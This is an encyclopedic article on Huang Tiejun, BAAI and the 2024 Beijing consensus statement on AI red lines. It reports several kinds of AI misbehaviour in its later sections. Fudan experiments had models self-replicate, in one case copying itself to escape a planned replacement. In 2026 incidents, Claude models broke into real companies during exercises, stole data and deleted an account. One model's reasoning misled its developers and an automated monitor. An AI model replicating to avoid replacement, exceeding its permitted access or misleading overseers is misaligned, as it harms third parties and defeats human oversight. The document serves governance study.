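# Huang Tiejun and the 2024 Beijing Statement on AI Red Lines

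## Huang Tiejun, BAAI and the dialogues before March 2024

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a computer scientist at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed nonprofit research institute. In March 2024 he signed a statement with Chinese and Western scientists that named five red lines for AI, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never have, whatever their benefits. The statement came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists and governance experts from China, Western countries and elsewhere. BAAI was the Chinese partner for that meeting.

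Little is public about what Huang contributed there, but since 2015 he had been writing about machines more intelligent than people. Those writings are a better guide to his thinking than his name on a shared text.

### Huang's career and BAAI

Huang, born in November 1970, studied computing and industrial automation in Wuhan and finished a doctorate in pattern recognition there in 1998, according to Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*. He works on visual information processing and on brain-inspired intelligence, which means computing that borrows from the structure of the brain. In his work on advanced AI, he treats the brain first as a model to copy and later as a way to make the resulting AI safe.

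BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing attended by the minister of science and technology and the city's mayor. It was under the direction of the Beijing city government and of Haidian, the city's university district, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). English-language pages translate Huang's post there as dean, president or director. He held it until February 2024, when Wang Zhongyuan, a former vice-president of the video company Kuaishou, succeeded him. The February date comes from *Wang Zhongyuan*, an entry in labindex, an unofficial index of AI laboratories.

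Huang then became chairman, but English-language sources are inconsistent about the change. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, still used the title in October 2023, and labindex lists both men with a chairman's title at the same time. As late as October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), listed Huang as dean and Zhang as chairman. Huang's present post is clearer. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, about a 2026 interview, identifies him as BAAI's chairman and a Peking University professor.

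The institute he ran for those five years receives funding from the city of Beijing and the national Ministry of Science and Technology, and trains its own models. It was among the first organisations in China to build large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and its Wudao models drew attention for following closely on OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. BAAI also trains people in AI. The Substack essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* repeats its nickname, the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the officers' school that trained a generation of Chinese commanders in the 1920s. Huang described BAAI's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" in a 2025 interview reported by Peking University's *News & Updates* (2025).

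BAAI's role in AI safety has mostly been as a host. In 2019 it brought together universities and an industry body that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to write the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous work on making AI systems controllable and continuous research into the risks of superintelligence. BAAI's yearly conference is arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China, and in 2023 it included a forum on AI safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists speakers across that forum and its 2024 successor, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the researchers Chris Olah and Victoria Krakovna. The talks covered specific topics such as scalable oversight, the problem of how people can judge a system's work when it is too complex for them to check unaided.

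BAAI's own technical work on safety is more limited. As of late 2024, the "safety and values" category of FlagEval, its platform for testing models, covered help with cyberattacks and crimes as well as content that "maliciously slanders the CCP". It did not test whether a model could act harmfully on its own or escape human control, the danger the dialogues would focus on. From October 2023, Huang represented BAAI as a vice-chair of an expert committee on AI security and governance under the China Cyberspace Security Association.

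### The superbrain article of 2015

Huang's first known piece on the subject is a 2015 article about a "superbrain", a machine intelligence that could match or surpass the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the fullest account of the article in English. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building such a machine. He thought engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in a simulation, and that exponential technological progress would show by 2025 whether machines could overtake people.

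He reasoned that reproducing the brain's functions would supply the basic design, that the growing stock of data would supply something to learn from, and that electronic devices outperform living tissue. A machine can run without resting or dying, work with any number of other machines, and improve its own design, then use the improved version to improve it again. Writers on AI risk usually worry most about this last step, recursive self-improvement, because it could carry a system far past human ability before anyone had time to react.

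In 2015 Huang was not especially worried. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity would shed its physical limits and merge into a grander course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic: "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." The article ends with Huang's Classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there to do.

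He expected what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2045, a date the American futurist Ray Kurzweil had already popularized, and he has stayed near it since. AGI is an AI system that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind uses a similar definition. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

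Huang continued working towards such machines. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) reviewed the ideas and architecture behind computers modelled on the brain, starting from the theoretical limits of classical computers. Two years later, Huang and Yu Zhaofei co-wrote a paper about potential risks.

### The 2021 paper on the risks of AGI

That paper is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), a seven-page article by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and five colleagues in a Chinese engineering journal. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so "security risks" in the title covers what English-speaking researchers would call safety. For AGI, the paper uses "strong artificial intelligence" and adds the English abbreviation. This is clearer than another common Chinese term for AGI, which can also refer to much weaker general-purpose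 AI.

Huang is the sixth of the paper's seven authors, so any given passage may not reflect his personal view. The last author is Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. According to The Wire China, Gao led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Politburo in 2018. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper as part of a strategy study on AI. The seven were well placed and wrote for a domestic audience, more than a year before ChatGPT made the topic popular.

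Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can explain why a model produces the output it does. The second is that algorithms and hardware are unreliable. The paper's example is a stock-market flash crash, in which a wrong assumption inside an automated system led to huge pricing errors. The third is the "uncontrollability" of an AGI's "autonomous consciousness". Here the paper discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

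On that last danger, the paper borrows openly from Western writing. An AI told to make people smile might make them happy, or it might stimulate their facial muscles, and specifying which one people want is harder than it looks. The paper also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves as people wish only until they can no longer switch it off. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* ranks the paper among the most detailed academic works in Mandarin on how very capable AI might escape human control.

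The authors would judge how dangerous a system is by its abilities, motivation and behaviour. They recommend that, during research, developers check the theory, build interpretable models, tightly constrain an AGI's basic values and standardise the technology. Once a system is in use, developers should guard against human misuse and error, select the system's motivations and give it human values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises these measures as three strategies, namely understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build them. The authors also wanted more international cooperation on AGI, which is at least consistent with what Huang and Gao's field would be asked to do three years later.

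The essay criticises the paper's execution, calling it "rather meandering". The main problem is how the paper uses the word "consciousness". Its account of risks describes consciousness as the quality that lets an AGI escape human control. But its recommendations call for basing AGI on meta-learning (learning how to learn) so that it will become more interpretable and "develop consciousness similar to that of human beings". Taken literally, this would give AGI the same quality that the paper identifies as a risk.

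Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who also warns about loss of control, argues that it could happen without the system being conscious. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests a more charitable reading, in which the disagreement may be only verbal because "consciousness" might mean what Western researchers call situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. This reading fits the part on risks fairly well, but it fits the recommendations much less, since the word there seems to mean something like a human ability to learn from few examples. It is also not obvious that a system with one abstract method for learning everything would be easier to interpret, and it could well be harder.

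The passage on values has a similar problem. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the ones that do best, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would then score the rules, though the paper does not explain where the reward would come from. The next paragraph says that recreating human values this way "would be extremely difficult", and that the only real way is whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in a computer. The paper's safety plan therefore relies on Huang's earlier subject.

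The paper is weak as engineering advice but much better as evidence about Huang, who had gone from wondering about angels or devils to co-signing a list of ways AGI could go wrong.

### The pause letter and Huang's remarks in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Huang signed it while running an institute that trained its own language models. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another prominent Chinese scientist, also signed, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes.

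Signing probably required little sacrifice from Huang, because the pause covered only models beyond GPT-4 and would have fallen mainly on OpenAI and its closest American rivals. Still, it put him on record as willing to accept a temporary halt to the most advanced development, a stronger position than calling for more research. He did not hold to it very firmly, and by 2025 he was arguing for speeding up work on defences rather than slowing down work on capabilities.

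His remarks from 2023 suggest why he took the matter seriously. He said AI was already ahead of people in some narrow respects, because its sensors were more precise than human sense organs and a large language model had more general knowledge than any individual. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also quotes him, without a date, as saying that "the scary thing about AI" is that it learns nearly everything and runs thousands of times faster than a person. In 2015 he had listed these same advantages of machines over brains as grounds for hope.

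### The first dialogue, at Ditchley Park

IDAIS began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The four scientists who convened it were Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the foundation that runs the house. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI's notice, gives the aim as a shared understanding of the risks, and cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction".

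*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), contains the joint statement in English and Chinese. The signatories feared that AI might soon help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction, and saw "a serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether. In the English text, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The Chinese text is blunter, using *jiang* ("will") where the English has "may".

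Their requests were specific, and some were expensive:

- Governments should make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, open-source copies included, and should monitor large data centres.
- Developers of the most advanced models should submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.
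- Governments should define clear red lines and be able to shut down at once any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, before deployment and for the most advanced models during training too, that their systems would not cross them.

Four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, who signed as chairman of BAAI. Huang did not sign. It would be a mistake to read much into his absence, since he had signed the pause letter only months earlier and his own institute's chairman was there. BAAI's link to the dialogues therefore began with Zhang Hongjiang, and the Beijing statement was the first IDAIS text that Huang signed.

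The Ditchley statement asked governments to define red lines and enforce them by shutting systems down, but it did not name any red lines.

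## The Beijing meeting of March 2024 and its signatories

The second dialogue met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, less than five months after Ditchley, and this time the participants named red lines. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or deceive its designers and regulators about any of this. The English title of their text is "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence". The Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

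### Two days at the Aman Summer Palace

The participants met at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel beside the former imperial gardens in north-west Beijing. The fullest account of the two days is *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a notice FAR.AI published on 17 March. The Safe AI Forum, which hosted the meeting, was then a FAR.AI project, so the account is the organisers' own, and there is little independent reporting to check it against.

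On the first day, the scientists presented their research agendas in AI safety and discussed how governments might regulate very capable systems. The statement came out of those talks. Bengio said in the Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* that "a core focus" had been the red lines governments should impose on the development and deployment of AI.

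IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines each red line in a sentence or two and then gives a plan for enforcing them. Two of its more specific demands, government registration of the most advanced models and a third of AI research budgets for safety, were already in the Ditchley statement. Two dozen people had only one day to agree on the text, so somebody probably arrived with a draft, though no public account identifies who.

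It is also unclear when the wording became final. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the text to 11 March, but the Financial Times reported that the signatories issued it in the days after the meeting. Both could be true if the signatories agreed on the substance in Beijing and released the text later. In that case, the officials who came on the second day may not have seen the final wording.

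On the second day, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI start-up 01.AI. The scientists presented their proposal and talked about existential risks, and the discussion centred on the need for international cooperation. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The notice does not identify the officials or their ministries.

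The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials took part, and read their presence as "a signal of tacit official endorsement", so their attendance seems fairly certain. Their enthusiasm is harder to assess, because organisers have good reason to remember a friendly reception, and officials can say kind words in a closed meeting without committing to anything.

The officials may also have been welcoming cooperation in general more than the red lines themselves. Beijing already favoured cooperation. On 21 March, China was one of more than 120 countries to co-sponsor an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN General Assembly. Three days later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who had represented China at the British AI Safety Summit, said in a speech on AI governance that AI could threaten humanity's common interests. AI Safety in China noted that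 he announced no new official position.

### BAAI as host

The Safe AI Forum was new in March 2024. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had set it up to continue the series after working on the Ditchley meeting. It became independent of FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI's page about the dialogues.

BAAI's contribution to the meeting is unclear. FAR.AI's notice describes the forum as hosting it both "in partnership with" and "in collaboration with" BAAI, but neither phrase specifies who paid, chose the guests or approached the officials. BAAI's own account, if it published one, is hard to find.

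BAAI presumably supplied the access to senior Chinese officials. A young organisation inside an American nonprofit would have struggled to bring them to a day-long discussion of human extinction. BAAI had government backing and experience bringing foreign and Chinese researchers together at its conferences. The share of signatories from Chinese institutions rose from about a fifth at Ditchley to 13 of 24 in Beijing, which is consistent with this explanation, though some of that increase would have come from holding the meeting in China.

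BAAI did not become a permanent partner. The forum held its next meeting with the Berggruen Institute in Venice in September 2024, and the following one with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025. A fifth meeting took place in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

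*“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025), a report on the Shanghai meeting for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, credits the 2024 "Beijing consensus" to Hinton, Yao, Russell, Bengio and other experts. It mentions neither BAAI nor Huang.

### Huang's part in the meeting

Huang is recorded as having attended the meeting and signed the statement as BAAI's chairman. FAR.AI's notice lists him and Zhang Hongjiang, identified as BAAI's current and founding chairmen, among the computer scientists who worked with governance experts at the event.

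This slightly clarifies when Huang became chairman, which was probably between the two meetings. Wang Zhongyuan, the new director, also signed in Beijing, so the signatories included BAAI's founding chairman, current chairman and director.

What Huang said over the two days is unknown. Bengio is the only participant quoted in either FAR.AI's notice or the Financial Times report.

No known source credits Huang with drafting the statement. Of the people at BAAI, Zhang comes closest to being credited. In the introduction to *专访张宏江*, an interview with Zhang for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Cheng (2026) says that Zhang jointly drew up and signed the text with Bengio, Hinton and other scientists. This claim is loosely worded and was written two and a half years after the event, and the unnamed "other scientists" could include Huang.

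Still, Zhang is more likely than Huang to have drafted the Beijing text. Parts of it build on the Ditchley text, and eleven people, including Zhang but not Huang, signed both. Huang had co-signed a 2021 paper about AGI escaping human control, which the Beijing text also warns about, but so many people had written about that danger by 2024 that the overlap is almost no evidence that he drafted the text.

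In late March, after the meeting, Zhang and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who had also signed, both spoke publicly about AI risk. AI Safety in China described these as probably the strongest public statements either had made on the subject. The same issue includes no remarks from Huang.

Huang may have signed partly out of courtesy because his institute was the host, but that is probably not the whole explanation. There is some reason to think that hosts are expected to sign, since Dawn Nakagawa, the Berggruen Institute's president, signed the Venice statement and none of the others. But Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted and did not sign, so the head of a host institution could evidently take part without signing.

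Huang did not sign again in Venice or Shanghai. Zhang and Wang both signed in Venice, so BAAI had not withdrawn at that point. The reason Huang stopped is not public, and he may not have attended.

### The 24 signatories

The list under the statement has 24 names, and AI Safety in China gave the same total a few weeks after the meeting. Two details in the sources conflict with that list.

The first concerns Conor McGurk. FAR.AI's IDAIS page labels 25 people as Beijing signatories, including McGurk, who is not on the statement's own list. The page also labels McGurk as a signatory of the Ditchley statement, which doesn't list McGurk either. McGurk co-founded the forum, helped to organise the dialogues and did sign in Venice, so whoever made the page probably applied one set of labels too broadly. The Beijing statement almost certainly has 24 signatories.

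The other conflict is over the newsletter's claim that the signatories included "UK government officials". Nobody on the list fits that description. The two signatories based in Britain, Robert Trager and Toby Ord, both work at Oxford University. The newsletter's total matches the list, so officials' names could be missing only if somebody later replaced them one for one. That is possible, as IDAIS has edited the entries since 2024 (Hinton's now includes a Nobel Prize, and Gillian Hadfield's gives a later university post), but a simple mistake is much more likely. The newsletter may have confused signatories with other people at the meeting, or Beijing with Ditchley, where a former head of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence had signed.

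The table sorts the 24 by their main role and where they worked. Some could go in more than one row. Zhang Hongjiang, for instance, is also an investor.

| | Mainland China (13) | Elsewhere (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists at universities and research institutes | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Yang Yaodong | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Kwok-Yan Lam |
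| BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | |
| Governance, diplomacy and philosophy | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Toby Ord |
| Companies and investment | Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning | |
| Organisers | | Fynn Heide, Adam Gleave |

Hinton was the most famous newcomer and the third Turing Award winner to sign a statement from the dialogues. The other scientists from outside China were mostly North American. The exception was Lam, of Nanyang Technological University, who directs the centre that also serves as Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

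All four Chinese signatories of the Ditchley statement signed again, and nine more joined them. One of the nine was Yang Yaodong, who runs a research group at Huang's university on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The number of signatories from outside mainland China fell from 15 to 11. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, was among those who did not sign again.

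No serving Chinese official signed. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, is the signatory closest to a Chinese government voice. Xue is an academic who leads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and the newsletter describes him as highly influential in policy circles. Their signatures probably mattered more to the officials who came on the second day than another computer scientist's would have.

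The four business signatories were all Chinese and new to the dialogues. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu AI, which develops large language models, and Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tian Tian is chief executive of RealAI, a company that works on AI security. Tian Suning, also known as Edward Tian, is an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo. Their signatures did not bind their companies. Kai-Fu Lee, who met the scientists on the second day, did not sign.

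The signatories in Beijing included people from two Chinese developers that were trying to catch up with American companies, which had the most advanced models at the time and were the most likely to reach a red line first. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta signed. That began to change six months later in Venice, when Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement issued there.

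## The five red lines, the plan to enforce them and how they have fared

The Beijing statement spends only a sentence or two on each red line, so the scope of each depends on a few words. A system could cross the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception just by having the ability, even if it only showed it in a laboratory and hurt no one. It would cross the lines on power seeking and weapons only if it acted, so a dangerous ability it never used would not count.

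### What each line forbids

The line on replication and improvement rules out any system that could copy or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS's statement covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the line requires human assistance as well as approval, a developer could not give a system permission to build its successor and then leave it to work alone.

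The vaguest red line is the one on power-seeking, under which no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories needed "unduly" because almost any useful agent gains some power as it works. An assistant that books travel, for example, needs a password and a payment card. But the statement has no test for how much power is too much and does not identify who would decide.

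Under the weapons red line, no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The statement gives no baseline for "substantially". Advice that adds little to what a trained virologist knows could greatly help someone with no training. The conventions bind states, so the signatories presumably meant that an AI system should not do what the treaties forbid states to do.

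The cyberattack line applies only to systems that can carry out an attack "autonomously", so it does not cover a tool that only helps a human hacker. The attack must also result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not name a sum or explain what harm would be equivalent, though shutting down a hospital would surely count.

The deception line covers a system that can "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This is much narrower than a ban on lying, since an occasional misleading answer would not cross it. The signatories needed the line because enforcing the other four depends on tests. If a model could reliably appear harmless whenever someone examined it, a good test result would not show that it was safe. The line does not mention intent, so a system that misled its designers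 by accident could also cross it.

### The enforcement plan

Each government would first register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Registration would show governments what the most advanced developers in their territory were building and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This proposal is softer than the immediate shutdown powers in the Ditchley statement.

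National regulators would then adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and an international audit would check whether they had. Access to global markets would depend on passing the audit, which gives the plan some force without a world regulator. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with their own enforcement mechanisms to govern the development of AGI.

The market-access rule is the boldest part of the plan and probably the least likely to happen. The United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their domestic law, and the statement does not identify who would do the judging or who would close the markets. The rule would also do little about a system that a developer kept for its own use, which only domestic registration would cover.

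Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, using "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". An evaluation covers only the situations that the testers thought of, while a mathematical proof could in principle cover everything a system might do, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large language model. To pay for better methods, the signatories repeated the Ditchley request for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

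Neither the five lines nor the threshold for registration has a numerical definition. A regulator could not enforce "unduly" or "substantially" as written, and a developer accused of crossing a line could easily dispute what it meant. The signatories said researchers should work out how to measure the lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". That is a reasonable proposal from a two-day meeting, but it works only if the development of tests stays ahead of the development of AI systems.

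### Self-replication and the Fudan experiments

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems had already copied themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end.

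The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict with another program and shut down its own model.

Neither model was among the most capable of its time. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and rated those models' risk of self-replication at the lowest level. Pan and colleagues chose weaker models because anyone can download them. A system that depends on a model on OpenAI's servers cannot copy that model, so any copy of the system would stop working if OpenAI shut the model off.

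In March 2025, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each. Eleven replicated themselves at least once. The highest success rate was 70%, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded 30% of the time. Success rose with models' scores on a general test of ability (correlation about 0.69), so the researchers expected the problem to grow.

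They also described a system that copied itself without being explicitly told to. They told it that a new version would permanently replace it, and asked it to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes during the upgrade. It responded by setting up a copy of itself on another server. This result is more worrying, but the evidence is much weaker, because the request to keep everything running strongly hinted at copying and the paper reports a single successful case, with no success rate.

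Pan and colleagues quote the Beijing red line as one of the standards their systems had breached. The group's project page, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety organisation, calling this red line "one of the few that was relatively clear". The page also presents the result as solving a long-standing problem, with possible benefits for planetary exploration.

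The line is less clear than Segerie suggests. In the main trials, the researchers gave explicit approval by telling the systems to replicate. Whether they also gave assistance is debatable. Nobody intervened during a trial, but the researchers had supplied the program files, the start-up scripts and a machine to run the copy on. If that does not count as assistance, the systems crossed the line, because on a strict but probably correct reading the wording requires both approval and assistance.

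Crossing this red line may not have been very dangerous. When Colbourn (2024) posted the first paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters were unimpressed. Will Howard pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that anyone who found one of these models replicating could still shut it down easily. Joseph Miller called replication "just another programming task" and saw no clear link to self-improvement. Miller argued that an AI would need to earn money for more computers or hack into them to spread like a virus, and that models could do neither. David Manheim replied that OpenAI's best model was "shockingly close" to doing both.

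These objections are mostly right about the experiments. The researchers left a harder test, in which a system must first obtain its own computers, to future work. But the objections are criticisms of how broad the red line is. The Beijing Statement forbade the ability to self-replicate in any setting, and a capable model with access to its own files and a command line will tend to have that ability.

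A red line about behaviour would be narrower. Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, proposed in 2024 to forbid even failed attempts at self-replication, because an attempt reveals "unacceptable intent". A World Economic Forum (2025) article that refers to the Beijing statement likewise describes "behavioural red lines", including one against unauthorized self-replication. By that standard, a system that copies itself on request has done little wrong, and the upgrade case matters much more than the other trials.

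Tests for both versions arrived only after the Fudan group had reported its results, although the Beijing signatories had wanted the tests to come first. *SOCK*, a benchmark published in September 2025, attempted to provide a standard test of self-replication from start to finish, which did not then exist. The eight models tested succeeded on 65% of the combinations of model and task. The benchmark separates copying a file on one machine from copying to another machine, which is harder and riskier. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, published the same month, tests behaviour by giving agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running, and observing whether they replicate along the way.

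### Cyberattacks and the Claude incidents of 2026

The red line on cyberattacks was tested outside the laboratory in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

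Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter a live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. It downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise, then gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

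The attacks were autonomous in the ordinary sense. In each run, a single model worked for 10 to 34 hours. People had told the models to attack something, but the models found the real targets and chose the methods themselves.

The damage is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, identifies the Opus 4.7 case as the most serious. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither report gives a figure for anyone's losses. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July had not noticed the intrusions, so they probably had not suffered large, immediate losses. Stolen data and a deleted account are real harms, but calling them equivalent to "serious financial losses" would be a stretch, so on the public record the attacks themselves probably did not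 reach the threshold.

But the line is about ability, and by that standard it has probably been crossed. A model that can delete accounts from a live company system could presumably cause a serious loss somewhere. The Claude models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents do not show that they could breach a well-defended target. OpenAI's models had gone further that July. They escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

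The red line applies even to models tested without their usual safeguards, because the Beijing signatories wanted the lines to cover "developed or deployed systems", and a model under test is a developed system. Anthropic could say that the models in the three main incidents lacked these safeguards, which would have blocked the incidents in the versions it sells. This is a good reason to worry less about ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident to which the safeguards are irrelevant. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given an unprotected Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

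The case also bears on the deception line. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models kept treating the real internet as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and admitted relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies identified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new automated monitors.

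Mythos 5's account of itself led its designers at Anthropic to underestimate how readily it would do harm, and their tests before release had not revealed this either. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, but the Beijing wording does not require that. The case does not cross the red line because the wording covers only systems that mislead "consistently". Anthropic corrected its judgement within two months, and most of its other monitors would have caught the behaviour.

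In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents.

### Red lines after Beijing

The Beijing signatories called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later dialogues, but summaries of the later statements mention no sixth line. The scientists worked instead on how to make governments and developers keep to such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, called for emergency preparedness, a framework for safety assurance and research into independent verification.

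The Shanghai statement of July 2025 returned to red lines, now called "Global Verifiable Red Lines". The word "verifiable" addresses the complaint about missing thresholds, though the measurements are still to come. According to IDAIS, the signatories, who included Pan Xudong of the Fudan study, wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked for monitoring after a system's release as well as tests before it, which makes sense if tests can miss problems.

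The signatories' view of deception had changed more. In Beijing they treated it as an ability to prevent, but in Shanghai they wrote that some systems already had "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They did not claim that any system could do so consistently.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, moved the idea from scientists' meetings towards diplomacy. Its backers asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and left the choice of lines to the negotiators. Unlike the Beijing statement, the call set a deadline, but governments now look almost certain to miss it.

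The London declaration of 2026 has a different emphasis again. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the signatories asked states to prepare together for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure and developers to strengthen their models' safeguards. They listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. Less than two months after Tsinghua published the summary, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had carried out break-ins during tests, with no malicious user involved.

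## What the signatures showed about Chinese scientific opinion, 2024 to 2026

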